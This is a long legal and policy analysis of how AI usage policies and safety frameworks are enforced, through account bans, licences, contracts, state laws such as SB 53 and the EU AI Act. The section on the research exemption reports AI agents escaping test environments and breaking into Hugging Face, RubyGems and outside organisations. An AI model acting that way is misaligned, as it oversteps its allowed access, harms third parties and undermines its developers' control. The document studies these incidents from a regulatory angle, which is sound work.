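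Usage policies leave this choice to the developer. They typically give it a right to suspend a customer but no duty to do so.

### Cutting off access

A developer that runs its model as a hosted service can enforce its policy without a court. It can disable an account in minutes without having to prove a loss, and a customer who objects has to bring the lawsuit. Banning a small customer also costs the developer very little. A scammer with a $20 monthly subscription, for example, brings in $240 a year.

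OpenAI reported in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that violated its policies. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that it had banned a criminal who used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. These reports are good evidence that developers enforce their usage policies at least some of the time. However, developers choose which cases to publish, and outsiders can't tell how many violations they miss or tolerate. The published cases mostly involve criminals and propagandists, and a developer loses little by banning them. A banned user can also open another account or switch to a competitor's model.

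Lawsuits over misuse of hosted models are much rarer. Microsoft brought one in December 2024 against a group that had used its AI service to make harmful images. The group had gained access with stolen credentials, so Microsoft did not risk losing a customer by suing.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

In 2026 Anthropic risked losing a very large customer, the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War), over two restrictions in a usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The department had been using special versions of Claude through other companies' platforms. The policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous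 warfare. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws weren't written to address. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

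Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Huamani reported in *Judge* (2026). Anthropic's executives said the designation could cost the company billions of dollars, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

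Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the first statute. She said the department was free to choose another AI supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 for the department under the second statute, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the decision upheld restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, and that Anthropic said it was considering further review. Anthropic therefore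 defeated the wider boycott but remained shut out of the department's systems.

Anthropic's refusal is strong evidence that a developer will sometimes defend a usage policy even when it stands to lose a great deal. In the earlier model, B, the enforcer's benefits other than money from the suit, must have been very large. But Anthropic was defending the wording of its policy, and nobody had shown that the department had broken it. A breach would also have been hard to catch. Lin's order describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude.

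The department told the appeals court that it couldn't rely on a supplier that might "pull the plug" over its views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Providers can police hosted models relatively easily because they can cut off access, but that power can also lead a large customer to look for a supplier that promises not to use it.

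### Suing over downloaded weights

Once somebody has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't switch off that copy. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool on Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models. Meta said this violated its policy, but it could do little else. To sue, it would have had to identify everyone responsible, prove what they had done on their own computers, and find a court whose orders they would obey. Even then, a defendant ordered to delete the weights could keep a hidden copy. Because Meta gives the weights away, suing wouldn't have lost it any revenue, but there was also no lost revenue to recover.

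Llama's licence requires users to follow an acceptable use policy. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which cover models such as the image generator Stable Diffusion, also let people download and modify a model but ban certain uses.

If someone breaks these terms, the developer would much rather sue for copyright infringement than for breach of contract. A contract binds only those who accepted it, and damages usually depend on the developer's loss. Copyright can also be enforced against someone who got the weights from a friend and never saw the licence. A US copyright owner can ask a court to stop the copying and, if they registered the work in time, to award damages within a range set by statute, without proof of loss.

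*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the leading American case on when breaking a free licence infringes copyright. Robert Jacobsen ran a project that gave away software for controlling model trains. Its licence let people copy and change the files provided that they credited the source and described their changes. Matthew Katzer's company put some of the files into a commercial product without doing so. The trial judge thought this was at most a breach of contract, which would have left Jacobsen with little to recover because he charged nothing for the software. The appeals court held instead that the words "provided that" made these terms conditions of the permission to copy, so a person who ignored them had no permission and could be infringing copyright. It sent the case back, and in 2010 Katzer agreed to pay $100,000 to settle.

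AI licences are harder to enforce this way because they mostly restrict what people do with a model, not how they copy it. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court considered players who used bots in the online game World of Warcraft, against the game's terms. It held that breaking a licence term infringes copyright only if the forbidden act involves one of the owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution, and that playing with a bot did not. Writing scam emails with a downloaded model probably wouldn't infringe copyright either, even if the licence forbids it.

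A licence's drafting can affect whether breaking it infringes copyright or only breaches a contract. Stable Diffusion's original licence allows people to redistribute the model if they pass on its use restrictions. Someone who redistributes it without the restrictions is in roughly Katzer's position, while someone who uses it for a banned purpose may only be in breach of contract. Meta can terminate the Llama licence of anyone who breaks it, and any further copying would then be without permission. All of this assumes that copyright covers model weights. Courts haven't settled that, and there is a serious argument against it, since the weights are set by a training process rather than chosen by a human author.

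### *Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio*

An American lawsuit may decide whether people who receive software can enforce its licence, or only those who own the copyright. Vizio's smart TVs run on Linux, whose licence, the GNU General Public License version 2 (GPLv2), requires companies that distribute the software to make its source code available. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit, bought a Vizio TV in 2018, asked for the code, and sued in 2021 after receiving what it considered inadequate answers, according to Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source*. It sued as a consumer. Copyright holders had brought all the earlier American cases over the GPLv2, according to DLA Piper (2026).

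Vizio argued that the GPLv2 is only a copyright licence and moved the case to federal court, which handles copyright disputes. In May 2022 a federal judge sent it back to a California court because the nonprofit was relying on a contractual promise separate from copyright, as *SFC v. Vizio remanded back to California state courts* reported. In December 2023 the California court refused to throw out the contract claim, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024).

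The nonprofit argues that everyone who buys a device containing the software is a third-party beneficiary of the licence between Vizio and the programmers. It also argues that Vizio made a contract with it directly, because a menu on the TV offered the source code on request and one of the nonprofit's employees accepted. In December 2025 the judge tentatively leaned towards the second argument and against the first, mainly on procedural grounds, according to Software Freedom Conservancy's *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). In February 2026 the court left both questions to a jury, because the parties disputed what the licence was meant to do, who had asked for the code, and when.

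The case still appears undecided. Baker Botts gave the trial date as August 2026, while the nonprofit's case page, last updated in February, gives it as "late 2026". Rijo (2026), in *Harald Welte wins European SFS Award*, treated the lawsuit as ongoing in mid-November and mentioned no verdict.

If the nonprofit wins on its first argument, people who download an AI model might be able to enforce promises its licence makes to them, such as a promise to supply documentation. A win would help the pensioners in the scam example less. The GPLv2 is supposed to give a TV's buyer the code, whereas a ban on scams protects people who never received the model. The pensioners would need to persuade a court that the licence was meant to let them sue.

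The argument about the TV menu may be more useful for safety commitments. It resembles *Carlill*, in which the company made a specific offer and a particular person accepted it. If the company in the skipped-test example had offered to send the laboratory's report to any customer who asked, a customer who asked and got nothing might have a contract claim, and she would also have learned that something was wrong. The nonprofit is seeking specific performance, an order that Vizio do what it promised, rather than money. A customer could likewise ask a court to order the missing test, which would avoid the problem that nobody had yet lost anything.

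### Customers who pay for safety

Customers don't always need a court to put pressure on a developer. If an unsafe model costs them money, they will pay more for a safer one. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market with one AI provider and several competing businesses that use its model. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each business then negotiates its fee, decides how much safety training to add, and chooses how much to sell. Its cost for each unit sold is

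a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data the provider collects and k is the amount the business adds. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps less with each business's particular task. A higher b means accidents cost the business more, and a higher β means extra data reduces accidents faster. The term a is the cost that remains even with perfect training.

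The businesses bear all the costs of accidents, through lost reputation or fines. The provider bears none, but it still invests in safety because a safer model saves its customers money and it can capture part of the saving in higher fees. How much it captures depends on its bargaining power, φ, which is between 0 and 1. If customers pay a flat subscription, safety data costs everyone the same, and the m customers still add some data of their own, the provider collects

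n = (φ × m × ρ)^(1/(1−ρ))

With 16 customers and both φ and ρ at 0.5, the provider collects 16 units of data. If it received the whole benefit, it would collect 64, the best amount for the provider and its customers together, given how the customers respond. Tsoy warns about this underinvestment.

The shortfall doesn't necessarily make the final products less safe, because in the model each business adds to the provider's work until it reaches the level that suits it. But this wastes money. In this example, the 16 businesses have to collect four extra units each, 64 in all, to replace 48 that the provider could have collected once for everybody. Competition also leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, since a business with fewer accidents has lower costs than its rivals.

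The assumptions limit how far this applies to safety commitments. The model excludes catastrophic risks, which are the main concern of safety frameworks. It also assumes that the customers are alike, that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business, and that they know how much the provider has invested when they negotiate their fees. In the skipped-test example the customers don't know this, so the company could charge them for a safer model and still save the $50 million.

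Customers also won't pay to avoid accidents unless they bear the costs. A scam that costs its victims a great deal may cost the chatbot's builder nothing. Tsoy notes that higher fines for accidents would increase investment in safety, but someone has to impose the fines. Customer pressure works best for errors that embarrass a business in front of its own customers, and it may work well there without any enforcer.

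### Better contracts

AI companies and their customers could write contracts that outsiders can enforce, most simply by naming third-party beneficiaries. Commercial contracts often rule these out, but a usage policy could, for example, let anyone whom a user impersonates with a model enforce the ban on impersonation against that user. A developer worried about being drawn into thousands of claims from strangers could instead name a single organization, such as a consumer group, which would have to choose its cases.

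That organization would still need a reason to sue, which fixed damages could provide. Suppose the company in the skipped-test example had agreed with its customers to pay $10 million to a named safety nonprofit for every model it released without the outside test. The nonprofit wouldn't need to prove a loss. If it had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect to recover $9 million, or $7 million after the $2 million cost of the suit.

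The company would still profit from the breach, because it saved $50 million. Raising the sum above $50 million might not work, since American courts generally enforce fixed damages only if they are a reasonable estimate of the harm from the breach, and refuse to enforce penalties. A sum chosen to cancel out the savings would look like a penalty, especially if the untested model had hurt nobody.

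Customers could instead hold back part of the price until they receive the laboratory's report. If together they paid the company $600 million a year and held back a tenth, the company would have to produce a report to collect the last $60 million. A court would probably be more willing to accept this as an ordinary payment term. Customers also wouldn't need to sue, and they would all notice at once if the report was missing. The company might still release the model first and run the test later, unless the contract also set a deadline.

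Requiring companies to pass terms on would help with long chains of companies. The RAIL licences already require anyone who redistributes a model to pass on its use restrictions. Contracts for hosted models could require each company to do the same and to report serious breaches to the developer. If an application builder failed to do this, the developer could act against the builder, which is easier to find than an anonymous scammer and more likely to have money. Companies could pass a developer's own commitments down the chain in the same way. A host could require the developer to promise outside testing in their contract, then make the same promise to application builders, who would have their own claim if the testing never happened.

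A developer is unlikely to volunteer any of these terms, so customers whose business it needs would have to demand them, or insurers would have to make them a condition of cover. Companies that build on a model can also complain to a regulator under the EU's AI Act, which may be cheaper than negotiating a better contract. Large customers could get better terms if they wanted them, but the Department of Defense used its bargaining power to demand fewer restrictions.

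## Regulators and the laws that make safety frameworks binding

A legislature can make safety frameworks binding by requiring companies to publish their own and penalising any company that doesn't follow what it published. California was the first US state to do this, with SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives its start date as 1 January 2026.

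### How SB 53 binds a company to its own words

The main duties fall on large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including setting risk thresholds, protecting unreleased model weights, and using outsiders to assess dangers.

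The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be a kind that the statute lists, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

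The company decides what to promise on most of these subjects. For example, it must describe its approach to outside testing, but it could write that it seldom uses any. If it writes that an outside laboratory will test every new model, the law requires it to have those tests done.

In the skipped-test example, the company therefore breaks the law when it releases the model untested. Nobody has to show a contract, a loss, or reliance on the promise. The company also can't lawfully keep quiet, because by the time it releases a model it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It must either disclose that no laboratory was involved, which makes the breach public, or commit another violation by claiming otherwise or leaving the subject out.

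For a company that would rather not run the test, changing the framework first is safer. SB 53 allows this as long as the company publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company might even argue that it can drop the promise, release the model the next day and publish the change three weeks later. A court might well reject that argument, since the duty is to follow a framework that the public can read, but the law's text doesn't clearly rule it out.

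Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The statute has no rule for counting violations. If the missing test and a false report about it counted separately, the company in the example could owe up to $2 million. SB 53 doesn't let the attorney general halt a release or order the missing test. But it leaves other laws in place, so he could ask a judge for such an order under California's general law against unfair business practices.

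### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since copied most of SB 53, including its definitions and its revenue threshold. The table compares the three laws.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a large developer must publish | Safety framework, changes to it with reasons, and a report on each new model | The same | The same, plus a summary and redacted copy of a yearly outside audit |
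| Deadline for reporting most critical incidents to the state | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney general only | Attorney general | Attorney general only |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
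| Private suits | No express exclusion, but private parties can't seek the penalty | The act creates no private right to sue | The act creates no private right to sue |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter about content than California's law. A company must describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California requires only a description of its approach. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services, paid for by developers, that can write further rules on reporting and publication. Those rules could close some gaps without a new statute.

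New York amended its law to cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Neither version would deter the company in the skipped-test example, which gains $50 million by skipping the test. With a 10% chance of detection, a $10 million penalty costs the company $1 million on average. At the current maximums, New York would need to prove about 168 separate violations to reach the $500 million needed to deter the company.

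For a company with an assumed annual turnover of $40 billion, a $1 million penalty is about 13 minutes of revenue. A penalty this small may still matter to a company that cares about its reputation, because a judgment would establish publicly that it broke its own safety rules.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

SB 53 had been in force for about five weeks when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI treated the model as its first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required extra safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If both claims are true, OpenAI failed to comply with its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

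OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that these safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with the ability to act on its own over long periods. Based on tests and the judgment of its internal experts, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. The Midas Project doubted that the tests could establish this. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

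The allegation was possible only because OpenAI had published both the framework and its risk rating for the model, which let outsiders compare the two.

The dispute also exposes a problem with letting companies write their own duties. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against whoever drafted it, but they often interpret an ambiguous law that imposes a penalty in the defendant's favor. Under SB 53, the defendant drafts the safety framework and can be penalized for violating it, so it isn't clear which approach a judge would take. OpenAI's good faith might not protect it, because SB 53 excuses reasonable, honest mistakes in a company's statements about risk but not failures to follow the framework.

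### Illinois's outside audits

Neither California nor New York requires an independent check that a company follows its framework. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is meant to fix this. From 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to examine whether it has complied with the act's framework and publication duties. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require this.

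The auditor must be competent in the safety of advanced models, and neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor's payment can't depend on its findings. The developer must provide everything the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, though it can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no copies. The auditor then reports any material departure from the rules and the reasons for it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

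This would probably expose the skipped test. The auditor would read the promise, list the models released that year and ask for the laboratory's report on each one. Noticing a missing report takes little expertise. Checking whether a laboratory tested a model well is much harder, and the auditor might not attempt it.

The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient. The act doesn't require companies to change auditors periodically. An annual audit could also come many months after a developer releases a dangerous model.

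There is also some doubt about who will do the audits. The law firm Akerman wrote in June 2026 that this kind of auditing had no widely recognised certification or licensing. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, warned that the result could be "process for process's sake". Daniel Didech, who sponsored the bill in the Illinois House, answered that a market was developing that included large accounting firms. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. They may have believed in it, and may also have preferred similar state laws to a patchwork.

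Even a perfect audit would not raise the penalty, which is far below the $50 million gain in the skipped-test example. Its published findings could do more good, because customers, insurers and other enforcers can use them.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a company that provides one of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate it, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply even if the company has made no safety commitments. Providers can also sign a code of practice with more specific commitments, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. *Article 89* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to monitor whether signatories follow the code.

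The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. *Article 101* of the act allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The Commission can also fine a provider for ignoring a request for information or giving an incorrect answer.

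That last power would help in the skipped-test example, because the AI Office could ask every provider which outsiders had tested its latest model, without needing a tip from an insider. A company that had skipped the test would have to admit it or risk a fine for lying. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Office's first requests covered external evaluation, as well as security and how providers monitor the use of their models.

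The fines are also large enough to change a company's decision. If the company had a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. At a 10% chance of detection, the expected fine is $120 million, more than twice the $50 million gain from skipping the test, so the company would do better to run it.

This depends on the Commission imposing a large part of the maximum fine. The fine would have to exceed $500 million, about 42% of the maximum, to deter the company if it had a 10% chance of being caught. The Commission might hesitate to impose that for a missing test that had hurt nobody. It would also have to show that the omission broke the act or made the company's risk assessment inadequate, because a promise on a website isn't automatically a duty under EU law.

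Smaller companies face smaller fines. A developer with a turnover of $1 billion could owe at most about $30 million, so it would profit from skipping the test even if it were certain to be caught. A model's danger doesn't necessarily depend on its developer's revenue. For these companies, the Commission's power to restrict a model may be a better deterrent than the fine.

Companies that build products on someone else's model, which the act calls downstream providers, have a right to complain about breaches of the model rules. The Commission opened a channel for these complaints in July 2026 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* notes that the complaints can concern risk assessment as well as paperwork. The chatbot builder in the scam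 example could therefore complain about its supplier's testing without paying for a lawsuit. But it would need some evidence, and it might not want to quarrel with the company whose model it depends on.

The public has less access. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints from anyone about certain AI systems, but the form is not meant for breaches of the general-purpose model rules. People worried about a skipped test can still write to the AI Office, as Californians can write to their attorney general, but they have no formal complaint procedure.

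### OpenAI, Anthropic and the research exemption

The Commission's first big cases may depend on whether the act covers models that companies are still testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin summarises.

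On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The companies' best legal argument probably rests on the act's definition of a general-purpose model, which, as quoted in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If a model escapes from a test before anyone can buy it, the company can argue that the rules didn't yet apply. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher interviewed in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, pointed out that the act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company puts something on the market.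 He saw no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

The Commission replies that the duties cover a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This makes sense as policy, because a model that can break into other companies' computers is dangerous whether or not it is for sale, and a risk assessment that started only at release would come too late to prevent such an escape. But the Commission still has to reconcile this reading with the exemption's wording. It might argue that the exemption protects genuine research models and not early versions of a product, or that a provider with models already on the market must manage risks across its operations. A court may eventually have to decide whether the exemption applies.

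In the skipped-test example, the exemption wouldn't help the company much, because it has already released its model. It could avoid the act by keeping the model out of Europe, but it would lose European customers.

The case also shows how much the AI Office depends on what companies tell it, since the Commission's power to ask questions is most useful when it already has some idea of what to ask. Soares says OpenAI failed to submit a required report about another incident, in May 2026, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

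### Broken pledges as deception

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce some voluntary promises without an AI-specific law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their decisions. The FTC doesn't need to show that anyone had a contract or lost money.

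The FTC has long used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 after the agency accused it of breaking privacy promises, and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating that order. In January 2024, FTC staff warned AI companies that breaking their commitments about customers' data could violate the same law. But the agency doesn't appear to have brought a case over a broken promise to test a model for catastrophic risks.

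Such a case is possible against the company in the skipped-test example. If the company meant to run the test when it made the promise, its later change of mind isn't a lie in itself. But it left the promise on its website after releasing the untested model, so it kept falsely telling customers that a laboratory tests every model. The company would argue that ordinary customers don't choose a chatbot because of its biological weapons tests. The FTC usually presumes that an explicit claim matters to customers, though, and the hospital that chose the model because of the promised test would be a useful witness.

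The FTC's remedy is weak at first because the agency generally can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. The usual result is an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids further deception and may require outside assessments. Breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation, and the total can become very large, as in the Facebook case. A company could therefore skip one test at fairly little cost, but it would take a serious risk by skipping another while under an order.

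The FTC also has little political encouragement to try. In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told the agency to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. A future administration could change course. State attorneys general enforce similar laws against deception. SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 also forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and enforcing them doesn't require showing that a consumer would have cared.

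### Federal attempts to displace state law

Congress could end most state enforcement by passing a law that overrides the state acts. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, criticizing a "patchwork" of state rules and directing federal agencies to work toward displacing them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the administration can sue, support other people's lawsuits, or threaten a state's federal funding. Akerman reports that the Justice Department has a task force looking for cases to join and that Commerce Department officials have suggested withholding broadband money.

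This approach had some success in Colorado, which had passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI systems. Musk's company xAI sued, the federal government joined the suit, and Colorado repealed the law before it took effect and passed a narrower one. Akerman cautions that the law had already been losing support within the state, so Colorado might have repealed it anyway.

The safety framework laws have fared better. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days after the executive order, as National Law Review noted, and Illinois passed SB 315 the following year by 110–0 in its House and 52–5 in its Senate. In October 2026, the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* still counted both, along with California's law, among the enacted state laws. In November, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the federal government was grappling with the same questions. California's law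 is in force, but the framework duties in New York and Illinois have not yet begun.

A company could itself challenge the laws in court. Akerman considers three likely arguments against SB 315, which are that it forces companies to speak, that its terms are too vague, and that it burdens trade between states. It thinks the law is well placed to survive all three. Courts are fairly tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose facts, and the act requires companies to disclose their precautions without making them adopt a contested opinion. Vagueness may be a better argument, since the act doesn't define phrases such as "meaningful human oversight".

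The states have also tried to accommodate any future federal rules. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole act, but only if the standard also requires independent audits. A company that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would violate Illinois law, so the state could enforce the standard even if the federal government had decided not to.

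SB 53 also does not apply when it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. An agency that urgently wanted a model could perhaps insist on a delivery date that left no time for the promised test.

### What regulators have to gain

Regulators don't get a share of the penalties they win, unlike the private enforcers in Landes and Posner's model. SB 53 gives the attorney general's office no part of a penalty, and EU fines go into the EU's general budget. In the earlier formula, s is zero for them, so they act only if other benefits, B, exceed the cost. If a case costs California $2 million to bring and can recover $1 million, the attorney general has to believe that deterrence, principle or publicity is worth the difference.

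Illinois is a partial exception because penalties under SB 315 go into a fund that supports the attorney general's work. This gives the office a small financial motive to enforce the law, but with a 50% chance of winning $1 million, it would still lose money on a case that cost $2 million to bring. The cap on penalties also makes the office unlikely to pursue trivial breaches for the income.

Budgets affect which cases regulators can afford. New York and Illinois charge developers for the cost of administering their acts, which should protect the responsible agencies from some budget cuts. But the money goes to New York's new office and Illinois's emergency management agency, while the attorneys general bring the lawsuits. An agency could have plenty of staff to read incident reports and still depend on an overworked attorney general's office to act on them.

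Governments may find expertise harder to get than money, because they are trying to hire from a small group of people whom the companies also want. Ziosi and colleagues say that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Since working on their report, one contributor has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, while another has gone to Anthropic and a third to OpenAI. In Europe, Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the powers it needs but does not have enough political backing, resources and technical expertise to use them.

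Most state attorneys general are elected, which gives them a reason to prefer cases that voters can understand. A skipped test with no victims attracts little press coverage. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face had already become international news. An official who prevented a disaster by suing over a skipped test would get little credit, because nobody would know what had been prevented.

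Officials may also want to keep the industry in their state, as California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI suggests. Officials in Illinois and New York could face more or less pressure from developers than California's do. They have less of the industry to lose, but a developer could more easily threaten to withdraw its models from one state than to leave its home state. European officials put few local jobs at risk by fining an American developer, but they may worry about retaliation from Washington or about European businesses losing access to the best models.

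Regulators may still act, because people who take jobs in a safety office often care about safety, and an agency with a new law usually wants to show that the law works. But these motives are strongest for visible incidents and weakest for quiet breaches like the skipped test, which are also the hardest to discover.

### Do enforceable promises become weaker?

If a company can be punished for breaking its promises, it has a reason to promise less. Its lawyers might replace "an outside laboratory will test each model" with "we may consult outside experts where appropriate". The company would then comply fully with a promise that requires nothing of it, and the public would be worse off than with an ambitious promise that companies mostly kept.

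The objection is plausible, but the 2025 study of twelve developers' frameworks found conditional wording, and later versions that weakened earlier ones, before SB 53 took effect. In its April 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it might adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable protections, but that it would first confirm that the risks had changed and say publicly what it was doing. OpenAI's stated concern was competition, and it could not have added this clause to avoid a penalty under SB 53, which hadn't yet passed.

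Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause training if a model's abilities outpaced its safety measures. Version 3, published in February 2026, dropped that as a unilateral commitment. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which Anthropic describes as targets rather than hard commitments.

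Anthropic said that if one careful developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could end up less safe. It also said that some of the older requirements would be very hard for a single company to meet, and that governments had been slower to act than it had hoped. These are serious reasons, and a promise that would be harmful to keep isn't a good one. Still, the old commitment was valuable partly because it was supposed to bind Anthropic under competitive pressure, which is when the company withdrew it.

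Fear of SB 53 probably wasn't the main cause, because Anthropic already had a separate document for complying with that law. It published this Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, in addition to the Preparedness Framework at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

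A company that splits its promises between two documents may be a more realistic danger than one that writes a single weak document. It can put its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and its safer ones in the framework that the state enforces. If OpenAI's newer document is its framework under SB 53, the attorney general may no longer be able to enforce a promise that appears only in the older one as a framework duty. Anyone checking a company's compliance therefore needs to know which document contains the promise and which one the company has adopted under the law.

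SB 53 also partly covers voluntary documents, because it forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If the company in the skipped-test example had put its testing promise in a separate policy and kept advertising it after releasing the untested model, the attorney general could still sue over the false impression. The company would have a defence if it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith, but that would be hard to show if it knew it had skipped the test.

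A company that faces a 10% chance of a $1 million penalty for breaking a promise saves only $100,000 on average by deleting the promise first. That isn't much of a reason to weaken a framework, although cautious lawyers may do it anyway. Larger penalties would deter more breaches but would also give companies a stronger reason to promise less, so raising the penalty alone could backfire if companies remain free to choose what they promise.

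Legislators can avoid this by setting a minimum that companies can't delete. SB 53 does so only in part, because it lists subjects a framework must cover without saying how good the precautions must be. Under the law, companies must also publish a justification for each change, which makes weakening a promise more embarrassing but doesn't prevent it. New York's office could use its rulemaking power to require more detailed disclosures. Illinois's audits and the EU's duty to evaluate the most advanced models go further, since both apply regardless of what the company has promised.

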